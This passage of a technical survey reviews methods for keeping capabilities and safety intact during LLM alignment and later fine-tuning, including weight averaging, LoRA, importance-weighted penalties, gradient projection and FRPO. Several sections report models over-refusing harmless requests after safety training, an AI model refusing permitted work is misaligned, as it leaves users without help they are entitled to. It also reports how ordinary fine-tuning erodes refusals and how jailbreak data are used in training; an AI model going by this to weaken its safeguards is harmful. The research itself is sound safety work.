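The original weights still make up 37% of the reference after 100 updates, but less than 0.01% after 1,000. The reference trails the model by roughly 100 updates, so the penalty limits how fast the model moves but hardly limits how far it ends up from the SFT model. At β = 0.1, training with a fixed SFT reference plateaued at a reward of about −0.62. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the plateau to about −0.46. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. Training with the moving reference reached higher rewards than the fixed reference did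 at either β, and its reward was at least as high at any given KL.

The second step works on the change each run has made, δ = θ − θ_start. These two changes turned out to be almost perpendicular, even though the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. The plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 0.5 · (δ₁ + δ₂), which is only 71% as long as either, so averaging pulls the model back toward the start. Spherical interpolation restores the length. At 90 degrees and equal shares it gives

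δ_merged = 0.71 · (δ₁ + δ₂)

WARP applies spherical interpolation separately to each of the model's 28 layers. The spherical merge earned a higher reward than either run or the plain average, at a slightly higher KL. The choice between spherical and linear interpolation matters much less for the merges by Hu and colleagues, who interpolated whole sets of weights. Those weights point in nearly the same direction before and after training, and at small angles the two formulas are almost the same.

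The third step is the interpolation from the beginning of this section, with α = 0.3. Moving back toward the initial weights reduced KL proportionally more than it reduced reward. The resulting Pareto front lay above the points the two training runs passed through, so here averaging did beat early stopping, at least by the reward model's scores. Training for longer and then moving further back also gave better results than training briefly. Merging up to five runs instead of two improved the front further.

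Ramé and colleagues compared the models with three open competitors. In the side-by-side ratings, 0.5 means "slightly better", 1 means "better" and 1.5 means "much better", so a positive average means raters preferred the Gemma model overall.

| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
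| One run with moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 iteration | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, 3 iterations | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 iterations | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

On its own, the moving reference only matched the official release. Merging and moving back added most of the improvement, and iterations after the third added nothing.

The model from the third iteration also did better than release 1.1 on six capability benchmarks:

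| Benchmark | Release 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

These gains don't measure the alignment tax, because they are relative to release 1.1 rather than the SFT checkpoint from which WARP started. Ramé and colleagues measured forgetting by KL from the SFT model, but a model with a small KL on chat prompts can still have lost capabilities elsewhere.

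WARP also takes a lot of compute to train. The two runs took 9,000 steps each in the first iteration, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. That makes 46,000 steps for the best model and 66,000 for all five iterations, or about five and seven times as many as a single 9,000-step run. Separate machines can train the two runs in parallel, and the final model takes no extra compute to use. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training compute "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers turn more computation into better alignment. A proper test of this claim would give ordinary reinforcement learning the same number of steps and a well-tuned penalty.

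### Resetting to an averaged model

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, gets a similar effect from a single run. It keeps a moving average of the model's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the model's weights with that average, resets the average to the original weights, and continues training. The model loses some progress at each reset but recovers quickly because the average has kept part of what the model learned.

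The second half of the reset, restarting the average, ensures that each new average again contains a share of the original model. With a decay of 0.99 and a reset every 100 steps, that share would be 37% every time. If the average had continued instead, as WARP's reference does, the original weights would soon have vanished from it. By contrast, the reference resets described earlier discard the old reference and let the model keep all its drift.

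In its original tests, Elastic Reset achieved higher rewards with less drift in the same number of steps. The tasks were small-scale translation, writing positive film reviews, and answering technical questions with a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, all modest by current standards. Lin and colleagues later tested a moving-average method based on this work, and it did worse than simply interpolating at the end.

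Elastic Reset has a practical advantage over WARP, which needs at least two full runs per iteration. Unlike interpolation after training, it also lets the model relearn the preferences after each reset. However, the developer must choose the reset interval and the decay before training, whereas α can be chosen afterward.

### What happens to safety behaviour

Interpolating a model's weights toward those of an earlier model also shifts its tendency to produce harmful text toward the earlier model's. Hu and colleagues tested this with ToxiGen, which they used to measure toxic output (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

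| α | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

With 10% of the base model mixed back in, Gemma kept 98% of its gain in instruction following but only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen. Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain. A developer who chose α by accuracy, calibration and instruction following would have missed these losses.

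A behaviour that depends on a threshold can disappear faster than a smooth loss would suggest. If the log-odds of refusing a harmful request rise linearly from −6 in the base model (α = 0) to 2 in the aligned model (α = 1), the refusal rate is 88% at α = 1, 77% at 0.9 and 12% at 0.5. An aligned model with log-odds further above zero would keep refusing at smaller values of α.

Even this doesn't explain Qwen's scores, which stay flat from α = 0.1 to 0.9 and then jump by 25 points. The merged models may have lacked something that the instruct model had during testing, such as its usual prompt format. If so, the true loss of safety is smaller than the table suggests, but it would be risky to assume that until someone checks.

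Hu and colleagues argue that a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, and they state that no merged model is less safe than the base. Their own results don't quite support that statement. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge than the base, though by less than 3 points. Developers also need to know whether the merged assistant is safe enough for its users, which the argument doesn't address. Hu and colleagues do warn that any merge needs thorough safety testing before deployment.

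Neither benchmark measures refusals of harmful requests. WMDP tests knowledge, which refusal training may leave almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues trained on preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness but measured the result as a single reward, so their experiments don't separate the two.

The choice of endpoint probably matters a lot. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the drop in unsafe answers came at the SFT stage, so interpolating toward the base model would risk far more of that improvement than interpolating toward the SFT checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint is safer for undoing losses from preference training, but it can't restore the calibration and diversity that SFT removed. With either endpoint, testing refusals and over-refusal at each candidate α takes far less computation than another training run.

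## Low-rank adapters and constrained weight updates

Weight averaging lets the weights move freely during training and pulls them back afterward. The alternative is to restrict the movement while training is under way. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a 2021 method for saving memory, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 16, then B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Together, B and A contain 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The constant α scales the product BA, which is added to W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the developer can merge the scaled product into W, which leaves a model the same size as the original.

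LoRA trains few parameters, but the evidence that this protects against forgetting is mixed, partly because the number of trainable parameters is a poor predictor of how far a model's behaviour can change.

### Few directions, any distance

Limiting the rank of an update restricts the number of independent directions in which it can act, but not how far it can move outputs in each direction. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Let B be the column (0, −2), A the row (0, 1), and α/r equal to 1. Adding the rank-1 product BA to W changes the output for (0, 1) to (0, −1), while (1, 0) still gives (1, 0). Multiplying W by 1.01 is a full-rank change, but it moves every output by only 1%.

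Even a low-rank update can change a model's behaviour substantially. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls whether it refuses, so a rank-1 update might change the answer to most harmful requests. Unwanted changes can be just as large. In Yuan's DPO study, a LoRA adapter with 0.034% of the model's parameters lowered routing accuracy by 30 points. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyses a simplified attention model and finds signs of a fairly sharp transition to forgetting as the norm (overall size) of the low-rank update grows.

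*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods using singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into directions and gives each a singular value, or strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the model's existing strong directions. LoRA added strong new directions, which the researchers call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, the researchers cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the intruders themselves seem to cause forgetting.

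The configured rank only sets an upper limit on the rank of a LoRA update. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) found that the effective rank of LoRA updates, a measure of how many directions carry most of the change, is far below the configured rank. The paper proposes training the adapter to spread its update more widely to improve the balance between learning and forgetting. Consistent with this, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that when they fixed α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, the update became more concentrated and the model forgot more, with the same accuracy on the new task. Choosing a lower rank therefore does not necessarily reduce forgetting.

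### The dispute over forgetting

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim about LoRA and forgetting in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, both by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens and by SFT on question-answer pairs. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on two common-sense tests and a school science test. The table shows the best score on the new task, followed by the general score late in training, both in percent.

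| Training | New task, all weights | New task, LoRA | General tests, all weights | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, SFT | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, SFT | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA results are for rank 256, except the general score after SFT on code, which is for rank 64. LoRA preserved much more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly more after training on mathematics. At commonly used ranks, it learned clearly less from the code examples, reaching 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four epochs.

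Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA had a better tradeoff curve between learning and forgetting for code, while full fine-tuning had a better one for mathematics, a more qualified result than the paper's title. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard forms of regularization, and forgot less. The LoRA model's 50 sampled solutions to each programming problem were more varied than the fully fine-tuned model's, though less varied than the base model's.

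In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (May 2026), Liu, Wang and Zhang trained models at many learning rates and compared how much each checkpoint had learned and forgotten. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2 small, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave Llama-2-7B a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics. The optimizer had to match the one used in pretraining. Models pretrained with AdamW or Muon, a newer optimizer, did best when fine-tuned with the same optimizer. Liu and colleagues think that an optimizer shapes a model's internal activations during pretraining, and that updates from the same optimizer disturb them less.

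The two sets of results are compatible. Biderman and colleagues gave each method the learning rate at which it learned the new task best, and when Liu and colleagues chose rates the same way, they also found that LoRA forgot less. Lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, and some of the resulting checkpoints learn more and forget less than LoRA. However, the only 7-billion-parameter comparison in the reply uses the mathematics dataset on which Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning preferable. For code, where LoRA's advantage was largest, the new evidence comes only from GPT-2.

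A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning also needs a different learning rate for each. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the best rate for LoRA at about 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at least ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to answer in German and found that full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA with a learning rate about eight times higher. Thede and colleagues found that raising either the rank or the learning rate made models learn more and forget more, and they doubt that this tradeoff is specific to LoRA.

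LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when both learn a task equally well. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to equal accuracy with both methods on six classification tasks, and LoRA forgot less on all of them. At high learning rates, however, it forgot more. It also did worse when they trained on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, because every task added its own intruder dimensions. Alignment pipelines with several stages may have the same problem, although classification with a small model is very different from DPO.

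Most of this evidence comes from supervised training. The 2024 study's closest experiment to alignment was supervised fine-tuning on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad instruction dataset. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on chat quality there and forgot less in long runs. When Lin and colleagues did preference training on OpenLLaMA-3B, they got a better tradeoff from weight averaging than from LoRA.

### Refusal training with LoRA

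LoRA might suit safety training better than it suits code, since learning to refuse is presumably a simpler change than learning to program. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* with 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. They trained three instruct models by SFT on safe responses or by DPO on pairs of safe and harmful ones. Some of the full fine-tuning runs also included 12,000 general examples. Each cell shows the attack success rate on WildJailbreak (lower is safer), then accuracy on MMLU and MATH-500, all in percent.

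| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40.1 / 70.4 / 71.2 | 18.3 / 54.5 / 45.8 | 56.7 / 56.8 / 10.0 |
| SFT, all weights, safety data | 0.1 / 67.2 / 60.4 | 0.1 / 9.3 / 32.6 | 0.0 / 6.3 / 0.4 |
| SFT, all weights, safety and general data | 16.3 / 68.8 / 61.4 | 15.3 / 63.4 / 42.0 | 29.4 / 55.5 / 14.4 |
| SFT, LoRA, safety data | 7.8 / 69.5 / 70.2 | 0.5 / 53.5 / 45.6 | 7.2 / 53.4 / 12.6 |
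| DPO, all weights, safety data | 16.0 / 70.0 / 66.4 | 6.5 / 11.8 / 45.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
| DPO, all weights, safety and general data | 30.0 / 70.5 / 69.2 | 21.2 / 55.0 / 47.4 | 37.2 / 53.0 / 11.4 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.4 / 70.2 / 71.6 | 11.2 / 54.4 / 46.2 | 40.0 / 55.1 / 11.8 |

With SFT, LoRA made all three models safer than full fine-tuning with general data did, and on Qwen and Llama it lowered no capability score by more than 2% of its starting value. The results for DPO are less clear. LoRA beat full DPO with general data on all three of the study's jailbreak tests for Llama but did worse on all three for Mistral, where it preserved slightly more capability. The evidence for LoRA as a lightweight way to improve safety therefore comes mainly from SFT.

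The collapses in the table probably come from failures to answer, not lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a score of 9% or 0.2% means the model mostly failed to answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Some of the MMLU changes may also reflect answer formats, because their starting score for Llama was only 54.5%, while another study measured 71.1% for the same model, and general data raised their score to 63.4%. Much of what LoRA prevented here was over-refusal, which matters as much to users but is a different problem from forgetting.

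Mou and colleagues also added new types of jailbreak in three rounds. After the last round, 1.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the LoRA version of Llama, and its MMLU score had fallen by less than a point. The damage that Shuttleworth and colleagues saw with multiple tasks did not appear, perhaps because every round taught the same behaviour.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried the same approach on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They ran SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested safety on two sets of harmful requests and reasoning on mathematics, science and code. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but much worse at reasoning. LoRA made them similarly safe and kept their reasoning close to the original, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on code. A rank of 1 was enough,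 and updating only 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well, provided they were in the middle.

The method failed on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. There LoRA gave no good tradeoff between safety and three language-understanding tasks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a theory of linear models in which the old task and the new one use perpendicular directions. If the adapter has Δ more ranks than the new task needs, then

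loss on the old task ≤ C · Δ / d

apart from a negligible term. Here C is the loss from forgetting the old task entirely, and d, its intrinsic dimension, measures how evenly the task is spread over many directions. The extra ranks do harm because the new data contain a little noise along the old task's directions. Erasing the strongest of those directions lowers the training loss slightly, so training spends its spare ranks on that. With three spare ranks, the old task loses at most 2.5% of C if d is 118.5. If d is 1.2, the bound offers no protection at all.

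On this account, reasoning survives because it is spread over many directions, while the simpler abilities of the small Qwen model do not survive. But the three models Mou and colleagues trained were also ordinary instruct models, and LoRA worked well on them. Model size or the choice of tests might explain the failure better than the absence of reasoning.

Sun and colleagues got a much worse result from LoRA. They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. The IFEval score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with full fine-tuning and to 16.8 with LoRA. The score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with full fine-tuning and to 29.4 with LoRA. Both LoRA models resisted nearly every jailbreak, so over-refusal may again partly explain the low scores. With DPO alone, LoRA kept Llama's score at 59.0, compared with 41.2 for full fine-tuning,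 but scored slightly lower than full fine-tuning on Qwen.

Differences in learning rate could account for much of this disagreement. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, which is relatively high for full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 100, whereas the usual ratio is about 10. In each study, the choice of rates favoured the method that came out ahead. Liu and colleagues swept the learning rate for both methods, but neither of these studies did.

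### Penalties on distance in the weights

A more direct way to limit the size of an update is to add a penalty for it to the loss. The simplest penalty is the squared L2 distance between the current weights and the starting weights. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights toward zero, regardless of where they started.

L2 distance treats all weights alike, although a model can be very sensitive to some and almost indifferent to others. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own price:

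L = L_preference + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,start)²

F_i is the importance of weight i, usually the average squared gradient of the model's log-likelihood on old data. The formula comes from a second-order approximation of the old loss. Earlier training ends near a minimum of that loss, where the slope is close to zero, so the curvature determines how fast the loss rises as the weights change. The average squared gradients, known as the Fisher information, estimate that curvature. Setting every F_i to 1 gives the L2 penalty.

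Suppose two weights have importances of 9 and 1, and the preferences can be learned by any pair of changes that add up to 1:

| | Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Distance moved | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Importance-weighted penalty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The importance-weighted solution moves further from the starting weights but causes only about a third as much forgetting. Keeping the total weight change small is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which weights matter to existing capabilities.

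The method has to store a starting value and an importance for every weight it penalizes, which takes a lot of storage for a whole language model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduces this storage by applying the penalty only to the LoRA weights. Compared with plain LoRA, this reduced the loss of earlier abilities by about 4 percentage points. Raising λ reduced forgetting further but slowed learning. The importances were estimated from public datasets that stood in for the model's original training data, and using a broader set of datasets reduced forgetting more. As with replay, protection depends on what the data covers, because a weight that matters only for a skill missing from the datasets will look unimportant. The experiments used an ordinary fine-tuning task, so they don't show how the penalty interacts with a preference loss that can keep falling indefinitely.

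### Projecting the gradient

Projection removes harmful directions from the update entirely, whereas a penalty only discourages them. Sun and colleagues published a version of this method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), in February 2026.

Let g be the gradient of some general-ability loss and s the gradient of the safety loss. Ordinary training changes the weights by −η · s, where η is the learning rate, and this changes the general loss by about −η · (g · s). If that number is positive, the safety step damages the general ability. Projection takes the unit vector u that points along g and replaces s with

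s′ = s − (s · u) · u

Take a model with two weights, g = (3, 4) and s = (2, −4). Then u = (0.6, 0.8) and s · u = −2, so s′ = (3.2, −2.4). With η = 0.01, the two steps have these effects:

| | Change in weights | Change in general loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | (−0.02, 0.04) | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Projected step | (−0.032, 0.024) | 0 | −0.16 |

The projected step keeps 80% of the progress on safety and is predicted to do no damage to the general loss. Sun and colleagues prove that it reduces the safety loss fastest among steps of the same size that leave the general loss unchanged. These results hold only for small steps and for the losses the developer chose to protect. The projection also removes any component that would have improved the general loss. If the optimizer is AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, the final step is no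 longer exactly perpendicular to g.

In practice, OGPSA protects two directions. It computes one gradient from a sample of 200 helpful answers and another from 200 truthful ones, then makes the two perpendicular. It removes the components along these directions from every safety gradient, and recomputes the directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. The next table compares OGPSA with ordinary full fine-tuning on the same 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, WildChat measures the refusal rate on toxic prompts, and SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts. Higher is better in every column.

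| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| | DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 0.3 |
| | DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 38.4 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 3.1 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| | SFT, then DPO, with OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
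| | DPO | 63.6 | 41.4 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 1.6 |
| | DPO with OGPSA | 72.6 | 49.4 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 3.4 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| | SFT, then DPO, with OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |

The Qwen results are more convincing than the Llama results. After DPO, the projected Qwen model was safer on both tests and lost only about half a point on MMLU. After SFT and DPO together, it recovered nearly all its instruction following with about the same safety. On Llama, the projection restored most of the lost IFEval score but also reduced safety, by 12 points on StrongReject after DPO. Gentler training without projection might have had the same effect. Each row reports a single setting, so the trade-off curves between safety and capability can't be compared.

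Sun and colleagues summarize the ten benchmarks as an average gain, which rises from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama in the two-stage pipeline. This average is of relative changes, so it gives very heavy weight to SimpleQA, where scores are very low. Qwen's recovery on SimpleQA from 0.5 to 3.0 accounts for about 7.5 of its 8.8 points. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement, and the other nine benchmarks together got slightly worse by this measure. The researchers advise reading the individual scores.

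It isn't clear what the protected directions represent. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school math problems, which contain none of the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests, Qwen's SimpleQA score after SFT was 3.4. That is almost the same as with the original sets (3.6) and far above ordinary SFT (0.8). One explanation is that any set of normal answers yields a gradient toward answering instead of refusing, and that projection mainly keeps refusal from spreading to harmless questions. The safety tests can't check this because they contain only harmful prompts.

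The directions have to be recomputed during training. Without recomputation, the SimpleQA score after DPO was no better than without projection. Recomputing them slows training. SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, though replaying general data took over 4 hours.

### Whether safety and capability are separable

LoRA safety patches, importance-weighted penalties and gradient projection all depend on some directions in weight space changing safety behaviour while leaving capabilities mostly unchanged. Without such directions, these methods could protect either one only by degrading the other.

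Research on refusal directions and the success of rank-1 adapters both support this. Mou and colleagues found that, in their models, the directions of the LoRA safety update were largely perpendicular to those of the original weights, more so than for updates trained on code or finance. The safety update also did the least damage.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a rank-1 update that is enough to teach refusal may still affect other behavior. Making an update perpendicular to the original directions doesn't guarantee that it is harmless either, since the intruder dimensions that caused forgetting were also unlike any original direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that their LoRA updates overlapped only slightly less with the original weights than full fine-tuning did. When they removed the overlap with the 64 strongest original directions, safety fell, and they had to enlarge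 the rest of the update to restore it. Part of the safety training had evidently used those shared directions. The final tradeoff between safety and capability was better on mathematics and science, slightly better on one coding test and slightly worse on the other.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested separability more directly on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version's and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of the two. Mathematics and harmful training involved the subspace equally, although harmful training would be expected to involve it more if the subspace were specific to safety. Keeping only the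 part of an update inside the subspace made both kinds of training more effective than keeping an equally large random part. With the mixture, removing the subspace lowered both harmfulness and mathematics scores, and mathematics scores fell faster than when they removed random directions. The results were the same when they built the subspace from safety training alone.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions whatever it is learning. This is strong evidence against fixed safety subspaces built from weight differences. It doesn't rule out OGPSA, which needs only enough of the safety gradient to learn from after removing a few current capability gradients. In the two-weight example, 80% of the progress remained. Protecting more abilities means removing more directions, and the safety gradient may shrink with each one. Sun and colleagues tested only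 one or two.

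## Whether alignment survives later fine-tuning

So far, this report has covered how alignment training can make a model forget older abilities. When someone trains an aligned model further, for example on legal documents or a new programming language, the model may also forget its alignment, even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on code, German summarization and science questions, one after another, in all six orders. After this training, compliance with harmful requests rose from 52% to 69% for Mistral-7B and from 6% to 34% for Llama-3-8B. The order mattered a lot. Immediately after training on science questions, Llama complied with 10% of harmful requests when that task came first, but an average of 48% when it came last.

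*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on only 100 ordinary instructions was enough to break refusals. Picking the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the damage, but over 52% of harmful requests still succeeded. Removing gradient conflict, as projection methods do, may therefore not be enough to preserve refusals.

### The same tools with the roles exchanged

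A developer who controls the later training can protect alignment with the same methods used to protect capabilities. They can use the aligned model as the reference model, apply the KL penalty on alignment prompts, and replay safety examples by mixing them into the new data.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested both ideas on the same 500 stored examples, which they added to 5,000 examples of each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. The loss was

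L = L_task + b · L_replay + a · L_match

where L_replay is the next-token loss on the stored responses. L_match is the squared difference between the two models' raw scores for every possible next token, and does the job of a KL penalty. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused, in percent, averaged over three task orders.

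| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1 / 13.0 | 5.8 / 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 / 3.9 | 38.3 / 11.1 |
| With replay | 1.0 / 66.4 | 1.2 / 77.2 |
| With matching | 46.7 / 18.1 | 4.9 / 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 / 60.5 | 1.4 / 72.3 |

Matching kept each model close to its original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Replay made both models much safer than they had been, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. When the researchers used replay and matching together, making half the stored examples harmless lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the new tasks hardly differed between methods, so they would not have shown these differences in how the models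 handled harmful and harmless requests.

Whether replay preserves safety also depends on the content of the replayed data. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, replayed preferred responses from a general helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. In two small safety-trained models, this raised the share of harmful requests not refused by an average of almost 10 percentage points compared with no replay. Most of the replayed responses were helpful answers, not refusals. Training Gemma-2 2B on such responses alone raised its non-refusal rate from 1.5% to 24.5%.

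Scoring errors can also distort the results. Paramkusham's keyword detector at first missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, so one model's non-refusal rate after legal training appeared to be 70% instead of 10%.

### FRPO: preparing for later training

Replay and matching work only if whoever does the later training uses them. Fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), which Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, introduced in February, instead changes the original alignment training. Its objective is to maximize

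min over Q of E_Q[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

where π is the aligned model and Q is any model that later training might turn it into. FRPO looks for a π whose reward stays high even at the worst Q within a distance ρ. The limit applies to the average over prompts, so Q may change a lot on some of them.

The assumption that later training keeps a model close to its starting point rests partly on experiments. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Mistral model in 48 ways, varying the data, the learning rate and the use of LoRA. Most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the starting model. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness collapsed so far that the model would be of little use.

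No one has to search for the worst Q, because it has a formula:

Q(y) = π(y) · exp(−r(y)/λ) / Z

This is the optimum for a KL-penalized reward with the sign of the reward reversed. λ plays the part of β, as the price an adversary pays per nat for moving the model toward bad responses. Substituting this Q gives the objective that FRPO trains on:

J(π) = −λ · ln E_π[exp(−r/λ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each ρ has a corresponding λ, but in practice the developer chooses λ directly. A small λ gives more weight to the worst responses, and as λ grows the first term approaches the ordinary average reward. Compare two policies, ignoring the KL penalty:

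| Policy | Average reward | First term at λ = 1 | First term at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always earns 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Earns 0.9 in 95% of responses and 0 in 5% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Ordinary training favors the second policy, but FRPO at λ = 0.2 favors the first because a modest shift in probabilities could make the second policy's rare failures common.

Each training step slightly modifies GRPO and uses eight responses per prompt. For each response, the code computes exp(−A/λ), where A is the response's reward minus the group's average reward. This value is largest for the lowest-reward responses. The code averages the eight values and updates the model to increase −λ times the logarithm of that average, minus the KL penalty.

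FRPO concentrates on prompts where the model is usually safe but occasionally slips. Relative to GRPO, at λ = 0.2, it gives a group in which seven responses earn 0.9 and one earns 0 about 6.5 times as much weight as a group in which seven earn 0 and one earns 0.9. The full algorithm also needs a baseline term and a correction for the small group size. Without the baseline term, the model degenerated into gibberish. Leaving out the correction made no visible difference during alignment, but the model was less robust afterward.

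### What FRPO preserved

The safety data consisted of 1,000 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, and 1,000 harmless prompts to guard against over-refusal. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the average of two harmfulness scores. For harmless prompts, a learned reward model scored helpfulness. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way with both GRPO and FRPO, and tuned β so that each model ended about 0.1 nats per token from its reference.

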